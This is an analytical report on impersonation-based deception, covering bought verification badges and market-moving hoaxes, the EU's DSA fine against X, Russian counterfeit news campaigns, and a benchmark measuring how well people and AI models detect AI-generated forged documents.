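The Eli Lilly case is much weaker evidence, although people often cite it as the clearest example of what a bought badge can do. On 10 November 2022, the day after Twitter began selling badges, an account with the company's name, logo and a badge announced that insulin was free. The company apologised the same day from its real account, @LillyPad. On 11 November its shares fell by more than 4%, cutting its market value by about $15 billion, and many people blamed the post.

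The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that the post caused the shares to fall. The market was open when the post appeared, but the large fall came the next day, after the company had disowned it. Other health-care shares also fell that day, while the wider market rose. The post might still have had an indirect effect by setting off a public argument about the price of insulin, which may have made investors worry about political pressure to cut it. In that case the shares would have fallen because of a real controversy, not because anyone believed insulin was free. The company's shares regained the loss in about three weeks.

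The fake fooled some readers and embarrassed the company. It spread without the paid ranking boost, which Twitter announced a month later.

### The Pentagon image, minute by minute

The third case does include a fabricated image, so it should be the most informative about realism. The times below are for the morning of 22 May 2023 in Washington. They come from The Washington Post's *A tweet about a Pentagon explosion was fake. It still went viral* (2023), and the price at 10:10 comes from The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter* (2023).

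| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly before 10:04 | A user called Walter Bloomberg mentions an explosion on the chat service Discord, according to the owner of the Twitter account OSINTdefender |
| 10:04 | OSINTdefender, which has a badge, posts the report and the image to its 336,000 followers |
| 10:06 | Walter Bloomberg posts the report on Twitter, where it gets at least 730,000 views |
| 10:10 | US shares are down 0.26%; Nate Hiner, a captain in the fire department of Arlington, Virginia, gets his first call about the explosion |
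| About 10:14 | Shares have probably recovered |
| About 10:15 | Hiner has worked out that the reports are false |
| 10:27 | The fire department posts a denial, and the Pentagon's police agency reposts it |

The recovery time is an estimate based on a Washington Post report that the Dow fell 85 points within four minutes and rebounded just as quickly. If it began to fall at about 10:06, it had recovered some 13 minutes before the denial. Hetzner (2023), in *Pentagon attack hoax that triggered brief market selloff illustrates pitfalls*, suggested that the reaction was short because the Pentagon confirmed that nothing had happened, but these times make that unlikely. Traders may have noticed for themselves that the building looked wrong, or that no other pictures or witnesses had appeared. The denial did end the story within half an hour, and several of the posts later disappeared.

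Hiner could check the claim quickly because he had better evidence than the picture. The department's alert system had sent him nothing, and the list of active emergency calls showed no incident near the Pentagon. He ruled out an explosion in about five minutes. The public denial came about twelve minutes later, after he had contacted spokesmen at the Defense Department and the Pentagon's police.

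Nobody has established who made the fake Pentagon image or why. The owner of OSINTdefender told the Washington Post that it came from the since-deleted Facebook page of someone who claimed to work in Arlington. Many accounts then shared it. Hurst's *How a fake image of a Pentagon explosion shared on Twitter* reports that RT, the Russian state broadcaster, shared it with more than 3 million followers, and that a post of it by WhaleChart, a cryptocurrency account with a verification badge, got over 500,000 views.

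The account that drew the most criticism was "Bloomberg Feed", which had a badge but no connection with the news agency Bloomberg. It clearly imitated the agency, but its effect on the market is unknown because the news reports don't give the time of its post. The accounts known to have posted before prices hit their low were OSINTdefender and Walter Bloomberg, both under their usual names. Walter Bloomberg isn't part of the news agency either, so his name may have sounded more authoritative than it was. RT, a genuine and familiar account, wasn't impersonating anyone but passed on a false report to its followers without checking it properly.

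The image wasn't very good. Hiner said that no building in Arlington matched the one in the picture, and other people noticed that a fence merged into the crowd barriers. Renée DiResta, then a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Washington Post that this "isn't an AI issue, per se", because anyone who knew Photoshop could have made the picture, and probably a better one. She thought the bigger problem was that Twitter had made its signals of trustworthiness useless. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights organisation that studies fake media, thought the picture was more likely to get attention because it accompanied an authoritative-sounding claim. Their comments suggest that the image helped as a rough illustration rather than as a convincing forgery, but nobody can say how far prices would have fallen on the text alone.

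Even the link between the hoax and the fall isn't certain. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank described "a very brief selloff" after the reports, and the timing supports him. But the stock market often moves by a quarter of a percent for no obvious reason, and Hetzner notes that investors were already nervous that the US government might default on its debts.

Badges also did not help the people correcting the story. The Pentagon's police agency had neither bought a blue badge nor received the grey one that Twitter gave to government bodies. Its repost of the denial had 78,000 views by 4 pm, about a tenth as many as Walter Bloomberg's false report received.

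### The SEC's account

At 4:11 pm on 9 January 2024, the SEC's account on X announced that the regulator had approved exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin, a decision investors had been expecting for days. Gary Gensler, the SEC's chair, posted from his own account at 4:26 that someone had compromised the agency's account. In those 15 minutes, the price of bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, or about 2%. After Gensler's post, it fell by more than $2,000.

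The intruder had persuaded a mobile phone company to move a phone number linked to the account to another device. That was enough to get in because the account lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. SEC staff had asked X to turn off this protection the previous July after having trouble logging in, and nobody had turned it back on.

Bitcoin's price rose because the post announced good news with the apparent authority of the agency that would make the decision. It is harder to explain why the price then fell below its level before the hoax. Some traders may have taken the correction as a sign that approval was less likely, while others had borrowed to buy and had to sell as the price dropped. The post's claim was false, but the SEC approved the funds the next day, and a reader judging the post by its plausibility would have had no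 reason to reject it.

### Comparing the four cases

| Post | Account | Price move | Duration | Doubt about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP, 2013 | Genuine, hijacked | Dow down about 1% | Several minutes | Little |
| Eli Lilly, 2022 | Imitation with a bought badge | Shares down more than 4% | About three weeks | A lot |
| Pentagon image, 2023 | Many, including an imitation with a bought badge | Dow down about 0.25% | About eight minutes | Some |
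| SEC, 2024 | Genuine, hijacked | Bitcoin up about 2%, then down further | About 15 minutes until the denial | Little for the rise |

The two clearest effects came from hijacked accounts. The AP post moved the Dow about four times as far as the Pentagon posts did, without a picture. This fits the idea that a trusted source matters more than a realistic image, but the comparison is far from controlled. An injured president is worse news than an explosion near a government building, and ten years of hoaxes may have made traders, or their programs, more careful by the time of the Pentagon posts.

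These four cases are also famous because prices moved, or seemed to. Hijacked accounts and AI images that didn't affect prices get much less attention, so one can't use these cases to estimate how often either kind of deception works.

### The European Commission's case against X

In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. X was fined €45 million for its verification badge and the rest for its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers who wanted data. The Commission didn't publish its reasoning, but Republicans on a US House committee released the full decision in January 2026, according to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026).

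Article 25(1) of the Act forbids platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives users or materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Commission objected to X loosening its identity checks while keeping practically the same blue badge and the word "verified". It did not object to weak checks in themselves, and it accepted that the Act doesn't require platforms to verify their users. On that reasoning, X could probably sell a badge that plainly meant "subscriber".

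Much of the decision is about how hard it was to learn the badge's new meaning. Clicking the badge opened a box with the text "This account is verified". The explanation of what this meant was on a separate help page, three clicks from the feed. Accounts that had passed an optional identity document check had the same badge, and the text in the box differed only by the letters "ID". Other platforms, such as Facebook and Instagram, added to the confusion by using similar marks for stricter checks.

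The Commission also estimated how long X spent reviewing each application. X had told it how many accounts its staff reviewed between late August 2023 and late January 2024, and how many people reviewed them. If those people did nothing else and worked 40 to 60 hours a week, the average review took at most 53 to 79 seconds. The staff and application numbers are missing from the published text, but both ends of the range imply that each person reviewed about 2,700 accounts a week.

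This is an upper limit on the average review time. Fabbri presents it as the actual time, but staff with other duties would have spent less. Reviewers may also have spent several minutes on some suspicious accounts and only seconds on harmless ones. Even so, a minute is too short for the kind of check Twitter once carried out, which could include contacting the person or organisation.

X mainly argued that the average user already understood the change from wide press coverage, its own announcements and the help pages. Early in the investigation, Germany's regulator had told the Commission that X's explanation was transparent and that there should be some public awareness of the change. The Commission replied that the press articles and announcements were mostly in English, while X's more than 100 million EU users may use it in any of 24 official languages. New users would not have seen the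 old coverage.

X also challenged the evidence. The Commission relied partly on the survey in *Account Verification on Social Media*, whose participants were all American, and didn't run its own test with European users. The Commission answered that the legal standard is how a typical user would react, which a regulator can judge without a statistical test. X's own risk assessment from August 2023 was stronger evidence. In it, the company acknowledged that some users might wrongly think subscribers' identities had been verified. X told the Commission that it had done no research on how users understood the badge.

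X and the Commission disagreed about the relevance of an experiment by Vaidya and colleagues, in which a badge had no effect on what people said they would do about a tweet. X thought the result helped its case. The Commission called it irrelevant because the case was about whether users could tell who was posting, not whether they believed the posts. That distinction seems right, since an impersonator needs the badge only to make the account's claimed identity believable.

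The Commission ordered X to stop describing users as verified without a reliable check, to explain the badge more prominently, to stop misleadingly boosting badged accounts, and to publicise the changes. Between May and September 2025, X had shown European users a banner about the badge, which received over 90 million impressions. The Commission didn't think this was enough, because each user saw the banner only once and the badge stayed the same.

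### After the decision

Brandstätter and Crofts (2026), in *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court*, reported that the EU's General Court had registered three cases against the decision on 16 February. Musk brought one, X.AI Holdings brought another, and the two companies that run X more directly brought the third. In March, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that X had proposed changes to the badge, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026).

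X has since changed its label for badge holders from "verified" to "Premium", but only for users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). X attributes the change to the Commission's decision and says that otherwise "It's business as usual". The badge looks the same, and subscribers still get priority in replies. The new label addresses the false claim of verification but does not seem to satisfy the order about boosting. People who still associate the blue mark with identity checks may not notice the new word. BEUC observed in July 2026 that X's users still regularly called badged accounts "verified users".

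X's action plan covers only the advertising archive and researchers' access to data, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The board of national regulators considered even this plan insufficient, mainly because of weak audit arrangements. X has six months to carry it out, and its appeal against the fine continues. Some coverage in July 2026 gave the impression that the whole dispute was close to a settlement. AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026), for example, mentioned the new label alongside the plan, which the Commission had just accepted.

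The US government has sided with X and applied on 24 September 2026 to intervene in two of the three court cases, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, quote a senior department official who accused the Commission of regulating American companies outside its jurisdiction. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had plenty of evidence and was ready to defend its position in court. The American argument, at least in public, is about who may regulate X, so a win on that ground would not settle whether the badge misled people.

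### Other ways to mark an account

Platforms have several alternatives to a badge that anyone can buy, and which one would help depends on what the public needs to know about an account. For the water company in the earlier example, people need to know that the company runs the account. Knowing the legal name of the employee who set it up would help them little.

X gives gold badges to companies and grey ones to government bodies. A badge shows that X accepts that the account belongs to the organisation, which is close to what the old blue badge meant. But some real organisations don't have one. In May 2023, Arlington's fire department had a government badge and the Pentagon's police agency didn't, so a missing badge didn't mean an account was fake.

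Since 2023, X has offered an optional check of government-issued identity documents, carried out by an outside company, Au10tix. Meta requires a document from individuals who subscribe to its badge. If the check works, it shows that the applicant had the right document, which makes it harder to pose as a named person. But a fraudster could pass the check under their own name, and many people share a name with somebody better known. The check also doesn't show that a person speaks for an employer.

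**Domain names as handles.** On Bluesky, a smaller social network, an account can use a web domain as its name. The owner adds a short record to the domain's settings or website that points to the account, and Bluesky accepts the name only if the two match. People who already know the water company's web address can recognise its account without relying on Bluesky's judgement, and nobody has to pay for a badge. But the check proves only control of the domain, so a lookalike domain passes it, and most readers don't know the exact addresses of all the organisations they trust.

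Bluesky introduced blue verification badges in April 2025. It awards some itself and lets selected organisations award others, so *The New York Times*, for example, can vouch for its own journalists. Users can tap a badge to see who issued it. An employer usually knows better than a platform who works for it, but the system depends on each verifier checking carefully and keeping its own account secure.

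| Mark | What it shows if the check works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's badge before November 2022 | The named person or organisation is behind the account | Most genuine accounts don't have one |
| X's blue badge | The account has a subscription and a confirmed phone number, and X has found no sign of deception | An impostor gets through a short review |
| Organisation badge | The platform accepts that the account belongs to the organisation | Genuine organisations are missing |
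| Identity document | The applicant had a document in that name | The person doesn't speak for the organisation |
| Domain as handle | The account holder controls the domain | The domain is a lookalike |
| Third-party verifier | A named organisation vouches for the account | The verifier is careless or hacked |

### Why a badge can't stop a takeover

Verification badges belong to accounts, so an intruder who logs in as the holder gets the badge too, however careful the original check was. The most careful checks also make an account more attractive to steal.

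When an account changes its name, handle or profile photo, X removes the badge until its staff have reviewed the account again. This makes it harder to buy a badge under a harmless name and then impersonate a bank, or to steal a badged account and rename it. But the people who hijacked the AP and SEC accounts wanted the existing names, so they would not have triggered a review.

A domain handle has a similar gap. The record that links the domain to the account stays valid during a takeover because the intruder doesn't touch it. Once the water company noticed, it could delete the record, and Bluesky would stop accepting the name. This would let the company disown the account without waiting for the platform, but only after the false post was out.

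Even careful owners can lose control of their accounts. In July 2020, attackers tricked Twitter employees over the phone and got into the company's internal tools. They targeted about 130 accounts and posted a bitcoin scam from 45 of them, including those of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and Apple. They took more than $100,000. Twitter temporarily stopped many verified accounts from posting, which slowed the scam but also kept genuine institutions from warning their followers on the platform.

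The SEC was luckier because Gensler had a separate account that the intruder didn't control. He used it to disown the announcement 16 minutes before the agency posted a correction on its own account.

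## Counterfeit news outlets and forged official formats

An impostor on Twitter needs to copy only a name and a logo, but a counterfeit news outlet often also copies a publication's web address, typefaces and reporters' names. A story that people would ignore from a stranger then seems to come from a newspaper or broadcaster they know. Most of the best-documented cases are Russian.

### Cloning a newspaper

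Doppelganger is a Russian campaign that cloned the websites of Western news organisations and filled them with government propaganda. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government-Sponsored Foreign Malign Influence Operation*, three Russian companies (the Social Design Agency, Structura and ANO Dialog) ran it under the direction of the Russian president's office. The department's account relies on an affidavit that quotes the operators' meeting notes and project proposals, so it describes the method in unusual detail, but its claims are still one side's allegations.

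A cloned news site needs a lookalike domain. For *The Washington Post*, the operators registered "washingtonpost" with the ending .pm instead of .com. NewsGuard's *The Who and How of Ten Years of Russian Disinformation* describes a bogus article from the German magazine *Der Spiegel* on a site ending in .eu instead of .de. Other forgers add a word to the name. Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026) mentions a copy of the German tabloid *Bild* at "bild-news", which Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, documented. The browser shows all these addresses accurately, and the sites can have valid certificates for them.

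Copying a page takes little skill and no AI. A browser downloads a site's text, images and layout to display them, so anyone can save them and change the words. Forgers often add the name of a journalist who works for the publication. A reader who looks up the name will find a real reporter at the real newspaper, so checking only the name makes the fake more convincing. A *Le Monde* journalist whose name appeared on one counterfeit said, "I have absolutely nothing to do with this content."

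Few people type a lookalike address by accident, so the operators have to bring readers to the site. Doppelganger used influencers, paid social media ads (some made with AI tools) and fake profiles. The people behind the profiles posed as Americans or other non-Russians and posted comments with links to the clones. A reader who followed such a link had therefore encountered two impersonations, one of a fellow citizen and one of a newspaper. The campaign also invented outlets, such as Recent Reliable News, that did not rely on an existing newspaper's reputation.

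The operators had a practical reason to use other organizations' brands. The EU, the UK and Canada banned the Russian state broadcaster RT after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and readers who still came across RT's articles could see that RT had published them. NewsGuard (2025) found that Russian influence operations overtook official state media that year as the biggest source of the false claims it had debunked about the war.

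Doppelganger's main aims were to reduce support for Ukraine and to influence elections, including the US presidential election of 2024. It also targeted Germany, Mexico and Israel. In September 2024 the Justice Department seized 32 of its domains. The department relied on trademark law, because the cloned sites used registered names, and on money laundering law, because the operators had paid for the domains on behalf of people under US sanctions. Neither ground required prosecutors to show that any article was false.

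When authorities seize a domain, the operators lose the address but keep their copy of the site. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* describes a central hub that sets the storylines, a layer of sites that pose as independent outlets in particular countries, and a layer of cloned newspapers. When the hub's domain is seized, the operators move to the same name with a different domain ending. *DOJ vs. Doppelganger*, an analysis by the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, argues that such American action has not deterred foreign operations. Doppelganger has slowed sharply since 2024, according to NewsGuard. The seizures may have contributed, or the operators' sponsors may have found cheaper methods.

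The campaign's effect on readers is hard to judge. The Justice Department gave no figure for visits to the cloned pages, and the operators' plans show only what they hoped to achieve. The effort they put into advertisements and comments suggests that the sites attracted few readers on their own.

### A logo and a voice

Other forgers put a broadcaster's logo on a short video instead of building a fake website. The largest such campaign has operated since 2023, and researchers call it Operation Overload, Matryoshka or Storm-1679. Its operators post on X, Telegram, Bluesky and TikTok. They also email their fakes to fact-checkers and researchers, probably to waste their time or to get coverage. *Operation Overload*, a 2025 report by CheckFirst, a Finnish company that investigates influence campaigns, counted over 700 such emails and nearly 600 separate fakes from September 2024 to its publication.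 The fakes impersonated more than 180 people and institutions.

Operation Overload has moved towards imitating organisations. *Stolen voices* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, described how the operators manipulated audio and images of real experts early in 2025. ISD's *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) found that in the following quarter, 70% of the campaign's posts on X imitated media organisations, up from 50%. The share imitating individuals fell by 30 percentage points to 7%. Euronews, the BBC and Deutsche Welle, the German international broadcaster, were the most frequent targets. ISD thinks the operators wanted to simplify production. A forger can also put a logo on a story about any subject, while an expert is credible only within a field.

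Forgers have repeatedly imitated Euronews, a Europe-wide news channel. In January 2026 it reported that they had cloned its reporters' voices to blame a Ukrainian refugee for a fire in the Swiss resort of Crans-Montana, in a video that used a picture of a 2019 explosion in Poland. In July an imitation of its programme *Europe Today* used an AI-generated voice to allege that $11 million had gone to the parents of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president. In September Euronews (2026) exposed another, about a deadly shooting by a Ukrainian soldier at a NATO exercise that never happened. The cloned voices in the January video probably did little that an ordinary synthetic newsreader couldn't have done, because few viewers could recognise a Euronews reporter by voice alone and their reason to believe the story was the channel's name.

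Even a very crude imitation can attract an audience. Indicator's *101 TikTok accounts masquerading as real news spread misinformation to millions* describes accounts that used the logos of CNN, the Spanish-language broadcaster Telemundo and others to get clicks they might make money from. Most had only the logo and a generic handle, and only about a quarter had some version of the outlet's name in the handle. Together they had 5.5 million followers, though some of those followers may not have cared who ran the accounts.

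On 30 September 2026, one pilot reportedly stabbed the other on a Flydubai flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv. The wounded pilot was Indian, and Israel identified the suspect as Omani. Within two days, people were sharing a fake BBC clip in which Sally Bundock, a real BBC newsreader, seemed to say that an Indian passenger had reportedly tried to hijack the plane.

Full Fact's *Video supposedly showing BBC News linking Indian passenger to Flydubai attack* (2026) traced the clip to genuine footage broadcast on 29 September, the day before the attack, in which the presenter, Bundock, wore the same outfit but was talking about OpenAI. The forger had changed her lips and voice, but the accent was wrong, the picture glitched around her mouth, and the text on the "breaking news" banner was not in the BBC's usual font. A faint AI watermark overlapped the BBC icon. The studio, presenter and subject were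 still plausible, since the BBC was covering the attack. The BBC confirmed that the clip was fake, and no credible outlet had reported anything about such a passenger. Full Fact did not establish who made the clip or how many people believed it.

### Wars and elections

Breaking news creates an opening for forgers because people are looking for reports that genuine outlets haven't yet published. In March 2026, soon after the US-Israeli war on Iran began, fake Euronews reports described "Ukrainian looters" in Dubai. They also claimed that Nikol Pashinyan, Armenia's prime minister, had a $170 million flat in the United Arab Emirates, which his spokesperson denied. The forgers used public interest in the war to attack Ukraine and Armenia, two governments that Russian operations were already targeting.

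NewsGuard has identified 106 false claims about the Iran war, with hundreds of millions of views between them, but that total includes claims that don't imitate any outlet. *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, DFRLab, describes a network of YouTube channels with synthetic hosts and automated narration. Their names resembled those of news outlets without necessarily copying a particular one. The channels had nearly two billion views and close to two million subscribers, and their owners probably wanted advertising money. An invented outlet with a plausible name benefits from people's trust in news programmes in general, much as an invented toxicologist benefits from their trust in toxicologists.

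Evidence from the US midterm elections of November 2026 is thin. PulseAugur's *Fake News Sites Impersonate Media Outlets Ahead of Mid-Term Elections* summarises a warning by Check Point, a security company, about sites imitating Reuters and Fox News. The summary doesn't identify the operators or say how many people visited the sites. Check Point's warning also covers phishing and the theft of passwords for political fundraising platforms, so some of these sites may have been set up to obtain money or data rather than to influence votes.

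The Straits Times' *France suspects meddling by Russia in run-up to presidential polls, says source* (2026) reported fake documents, AI voices and false social media posts aimed at two politicians, Raphaël Glucksmann and Édouard Philippe, ahead of France's 2027 presidential election. The authorities suspected Storm-1516, another Russian operation, which produces fewer and more elaborate fakes than Operation Overload and spreads them through networks of X accounts.

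### What AI changed

AI has made it much cheaper to fill counterfeit news outlets with articles, narration and video presenters, though such outlets existed before AI, and it contributes least to the layouts and logos that make them credible. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, found that CopyCop, the network of websites that Storm-1516 uses, had added at least 200 fictional media sites since March 2025. The sites probably carried AI-generated articles, and the operators had begun to use open-source language models, which they can run without a commercial provider that might cut them off. According to Novaknown, Chine Labbé of NewsGuard told France 24 that AI has made fake news sites free to set up. RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that Operation Overload's operators have also relied on free consumer tools.

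The most widely quoted measure of the increase comes from NewsGuard, which counted 906 fake reports in the names of 163 real outlets in 21 countries between March 2023 and September 2026. Euronews was impersonated most often, with 82 reports, followed by the French newspaper *Libération* with 39, the French broadcaster BFM with 35, France 24 with 34 and the BBC with 30. The count rose from 44 in the first half of 2025 to 421 in the first half of 2026, which the original title of NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* described as a surge of 850 percent.

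That figure is too high. NewsGuard has added a note that its searches in 2025 were less rigorous, and other counts suggest that it missed a lot. Cybersecurity Help's *Russia-aligned operation manipulates audio and images to impersonate experts* reports that ISD found 135 items from Operation Overload alone between January and March 2025. ISD's figure for posts on X that quarter suggests that about half of these imitated media organisations, which would be about 68 in three months. NewsGuard found 44 from three campaigns in six months.

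The 2026 figure may be too low as well. NewsGuard estimated in August 2026 that Operation Overload made about seven fake news reports a day, and in September it raised the estimate to about a dozen. Seven a day would be nearly 1,270 in half a year, three times the 421 NewsGuard recorded for all the campaigns together. Output has probably grown a great deal, but nobody has a good estimate of the rate.

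How much of the growth AI caused is also unclear. Wannenmacher (2026) points out in *Russische Medienfälschungen* that the count doesn't show whether each fake involved AI. The operators may have hired more people or shifted effort away from cloned websites. NewsGuard reads the increase as a sign that the Russian sponsors think the method works, which Wannenmacher rightly treats as an opinion. Sponsors can also keep paying for a method because the number of videos is easy to report to a superior.

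Quality has risen less consistently than volume. Operation Overload's videos are mostly simple, and the Flydubai clip had flaws a careful viewer could spot. A producer who can make a dozen videos a day at almost no cost has little reason to perfect any one of them.

### Does anybody watch?

ISD's 2025 report makes the best case that people exaggerate the threat. ISD studied about 300 accounts on X, Bluesky and TikTok in the second quarter of that year. X had removed 73% of the sampled posts, up from 20% the previous quarter, and TikTok and Bluesky had removed over 90%. The surviving posts showed little sign of real readers. Posts on Bluesky averaged less than one like. On X, one set of bots made all its reposts of an item within the same minute, and some TikTok accounts had more likes than views, which usually indicates bought or automated likes. ISD concluded that the campaign rarely influences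 real audiences.

ISD advises journalists to stop reporting on each fake unless it attracts real engagement or the tactics change, because regular coverage can introduce a fake to people who would never have seen it and make the operators look more powerful than they are. CheckFirst's similar but softer advice to fact-checkers is to avoid publicising isolated fakes and always mention the campaign behind them. The emails to fact-checkers suggest that the operators want the attention, though neither organisation measured how much a fact-check adds to a fake's audience.

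NewsGuard's Maitland and Sadeghi give the strongest reply in *Russia's Latest Target*. They accept that most of these videos, including the ones imitating NewsGuard, get little attention, but argue that one success can make up for the rest. In February 2025, a fake report with the logo of the entertainment channel E! News claimed that USAID, the US foreign aid agency, had paid millions to send Hollywood stars to Kyiv. It got 31 million views after Elon Musk and Donald Trump Jr. shared it. CheckFirst counted nearly 600 fakes over a period that includes this one. Even if nobody had watched any of the others, the average would be over 50,000 views per fake, while the median would be zero.

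ISD and NewsGuard agree about most of the evidence. ISD's sample began two months after the E! News video, and a quarter without a hit is weak evidence about the chance of a later one. They differ on how to value a rare success. Maitland and Sadeghi are surely right that the campaign is cheap enough to be worthwhile for its operators. It doesn't follow that the public suffers much harm, because the 31 million views don't measure how many people were persuaded. Many viewers may have disbelieved the video or already held the view of USAID that it supported.

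The case also makes it less clear how much the logo mattered. The E! News name may have helped persuade Musk and Trump Jr. that the story was worth sharing, but most viewers then got it from them. Viewers who trusted Musk had a second reason to believe it, which the forgers hadn't needed to fake. Maitland and Sadeghi note that both men had a stake in discrediting USAID, so they might have shared the claim even under a weaker brand.

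The three Russian campaigns have different records, and a general verdict on "Russian fakes" hides this.

| Campaign | What the forgers imitate | How they spread it | Evidence on reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doppelganger | Whole news websites | Advertisements, influencers, links in comments | No visitor figures from the US Justice Department; much less active since 2024 |
| Operation Overload | Video reports from known brands | Bots, fake accounts, emails to fact-checkers | Usually tiny, with rare exceptions such as the E! News video |
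| Storm-1516 | Outlets, journalists and documents, in elaborate stories | Networks of X accounts | Often millions of views, according to NewsGuard; some fakes fail |

Storm-1516 is the hardest to dismiss, as NewsGuard reports that its fakes "often" reach tens of millions of views. But InternetUA's *У Франції зафіксували першу російську дезінформаційну атаку на президентські вибори 2027 року* (2026), citing *Le Figaro*, reports that the July 2026 attack on Philippe, which used false reports about his health, did not spread widely and was easy to refute. Large totals can also come from many small audiences. In *Russia Targets Armenia’s Elections*, Sadeghi, Maitland and Lee (2025) counted 45 million views for 18 false claims about Armenia's government, not all of them counterfeit news. That is 2.5 million views per claim, but the claims appeared in 13,883 posts and articles, an average of about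 3,200 views each. An unknown number of these were repeat views or came from bots.

Nobody has shown that counterfeit news changed an election result. In March 2026, a fake Euronews article under a real journalist's name reported that the Hungarian opposition leader Péter Magyar had called Donald Trump a senile grandpa. Magyar won the election, but the article may still have lost him votes.

View counts barely capture the people who encounter a forged article's claims through AI search summaries. In April 2026, a fake article imitating the French magazine *Le Point* alleged that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers had deserted after being sent to France for treatment. NewsGuard put the number France had treated at about 6,400. Three days later, according to NewsGuard, Google's AI summary repeated the 20,000 figure as fact, relying on a report that cited *Le Point*. Google said that it could not reproduce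 the answer. If NewsGuard is right, the forged page only had to fool the first outlet that cited it, and people who searched then received the claim without the copied logo or layout but with the magazine's credibility still attached.

Exposed fakes could plausibly lead people to distrust genuine reports too. That would make the fakes harmful even when nobody believes them, but it can't be tested by counting posts and views. Meeting the demand for more publicity could also add to this distrust, since people can lose trust in a logo this way only if they hear that forgers use it.

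### Forged notices, receipts and screenshots

A forger can also use an image generator that renders text reliably to make a single picture of a notice, bank receipt or news page, complete with wording, seal and layout, so the forger doesn't need a domain or an account in the institution's name.

In *SYNCRED-BENCH*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test of whether people and programs can recognise such pictures. They wrote false claims in English and Chinese and used OpenAI's GPT Image 2 to turn them into 600 images. For comparison, they collected 450 real images of the same kinds from the web and edited some to vary the style.

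They sorted the fakes by two properties. Credible form is the type of document the image imitates, with 100 images for each of six types: news layouts, institutional notices, app and website interfaces, records such as receipts and certificates, charts and dashboards, and exam or admission papers. Credible circulation is the trace of how the document supposedly reached the viewer. A fake can look like a clean digital original, a scan with shadows at the edge, a fax, a phone photo of a sheet of paper, a photo of a screen, a cropped screenshot, or a file compressed by repeated sharing.

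Twenty university students judged a mix of 100 fake and 100 real images, five students to an image. Individually, they caught 60.2% of the fakes and wrongly called 35.8% of the real images AI-generated. By majority verdict, they caught 63% of the fakes and mislabeled 27% of the real images.

These figures are worse in practice than they sound, because most documents people see are genuine. Suppose 1,000 notices circulate in the water company's town and 100 of them are AI fakes. Judges as good as the student majorities would catch 63 of the fakes, but they would also reject 243 of the 900 genuine notices. About four in five of the notices they rejected would be genuine, perhaps including a warning about the water.

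Yang and colleagues therefore compared the programs at a fixed limit on false alarms. They raised each program's confidence threshold for calling an image fake until the program wrongly flagged no more than 5% of the real images, then counted the fakes it still caught. Fifteen general AI models that can read images caught 31.2% of the fakes on average before this adjustment and 10.5% after it.

| Judge | Fakes caught | Real images wrongly flagged | Fakes caught at the 5% limit |
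|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five students | 63.0% | 27.0% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 86.3% | 79.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.7% | 9.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.5% | 2.4% | 11.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 4.0% | 69.5% |
| Hive AI (commercial detector) | 75.2% | 0.9% | 75.2% |

Llama caught the most fakes of any general model, but only because it called nearly everything fake. The general models' scores also varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, beat the students on both measures. Three commercial detectors averaged 57.6% at the limit, while three open-source ones averaged less than 5%. In the invented town, Hive AI would catch about 75 of the 100 fakes and reject about 8 genuine notices. Newer general models have appeared since the test, so the scores describe an earlier generation of software.

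When models accepted a fake, their explanations mentioned its structured layout in 66.1% of cases and the conventions of an app or screenshot in 61.1%, both features that the forger had asked for. Yang and colleagues caution that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the effect of circulation traces also suggests that format influenced the models' judgments. Among the closed-source models, detection was 11.1 points lower for fakes that looked like photographs of a screen than for clean ones, and 10.3 points lower for cropped views. Glare and missing edges give the viewer an innocent explanation for anything that looks odd. Imitating a fax made the fakes easier to catch, by 9.4 points.

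The benchmark has limits. All the fakes came from GPT Image 2, the only generator Yang and colleagues found capable of the task at the time, so a detector may do well by picking up traces peculiar to that program and then fail on another. The researchers also measured whether an image came from AI, not whether its claim was true. If a forger made the same notice in a word processor, a perfect AI detector would correctly report no AI. Finally, the students knew they were judging authenticity, and nobody asked whether they believed the notices or would have acted on them.

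Images like these are hard to classify as either fabricated content or a false source. A fake photograph of workers at the reservoir gets its realism from the water, light and protective suits, but a fake notice from the water company looks real largely because it resembles the company's notices, so improving the image also improves the impersonation. The benchmark's two properties, credible form and credible circulation, roughly correspond to a message's apparent source and the history of how it arrived, which a forger would otherwise have to fake separately.

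Suppose a resident finds an image of the notice in a neighbourhood chat, believes it and passes it on from their own account. Checking the account would correctly show that a real neighbour sent it. But account badges and sender-address checks do not verify the company's name, which appears only in the image. The neighbour also makes the notice more credible, because a friend who seems to have photographed it on a lamp post sounds like a witness.

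An experiment could still separate the two effects by keeping the image quality the same and replacing the real water company's name with an unfamiliar one. The benchmark doesn't include that comparison. The comparison would work less well for receipts and charts, which people often trust because of the type of document rather than the institution named on it. A payment screenshot from an unfamiliar bank may still look like proof of payment to a hurried seller.

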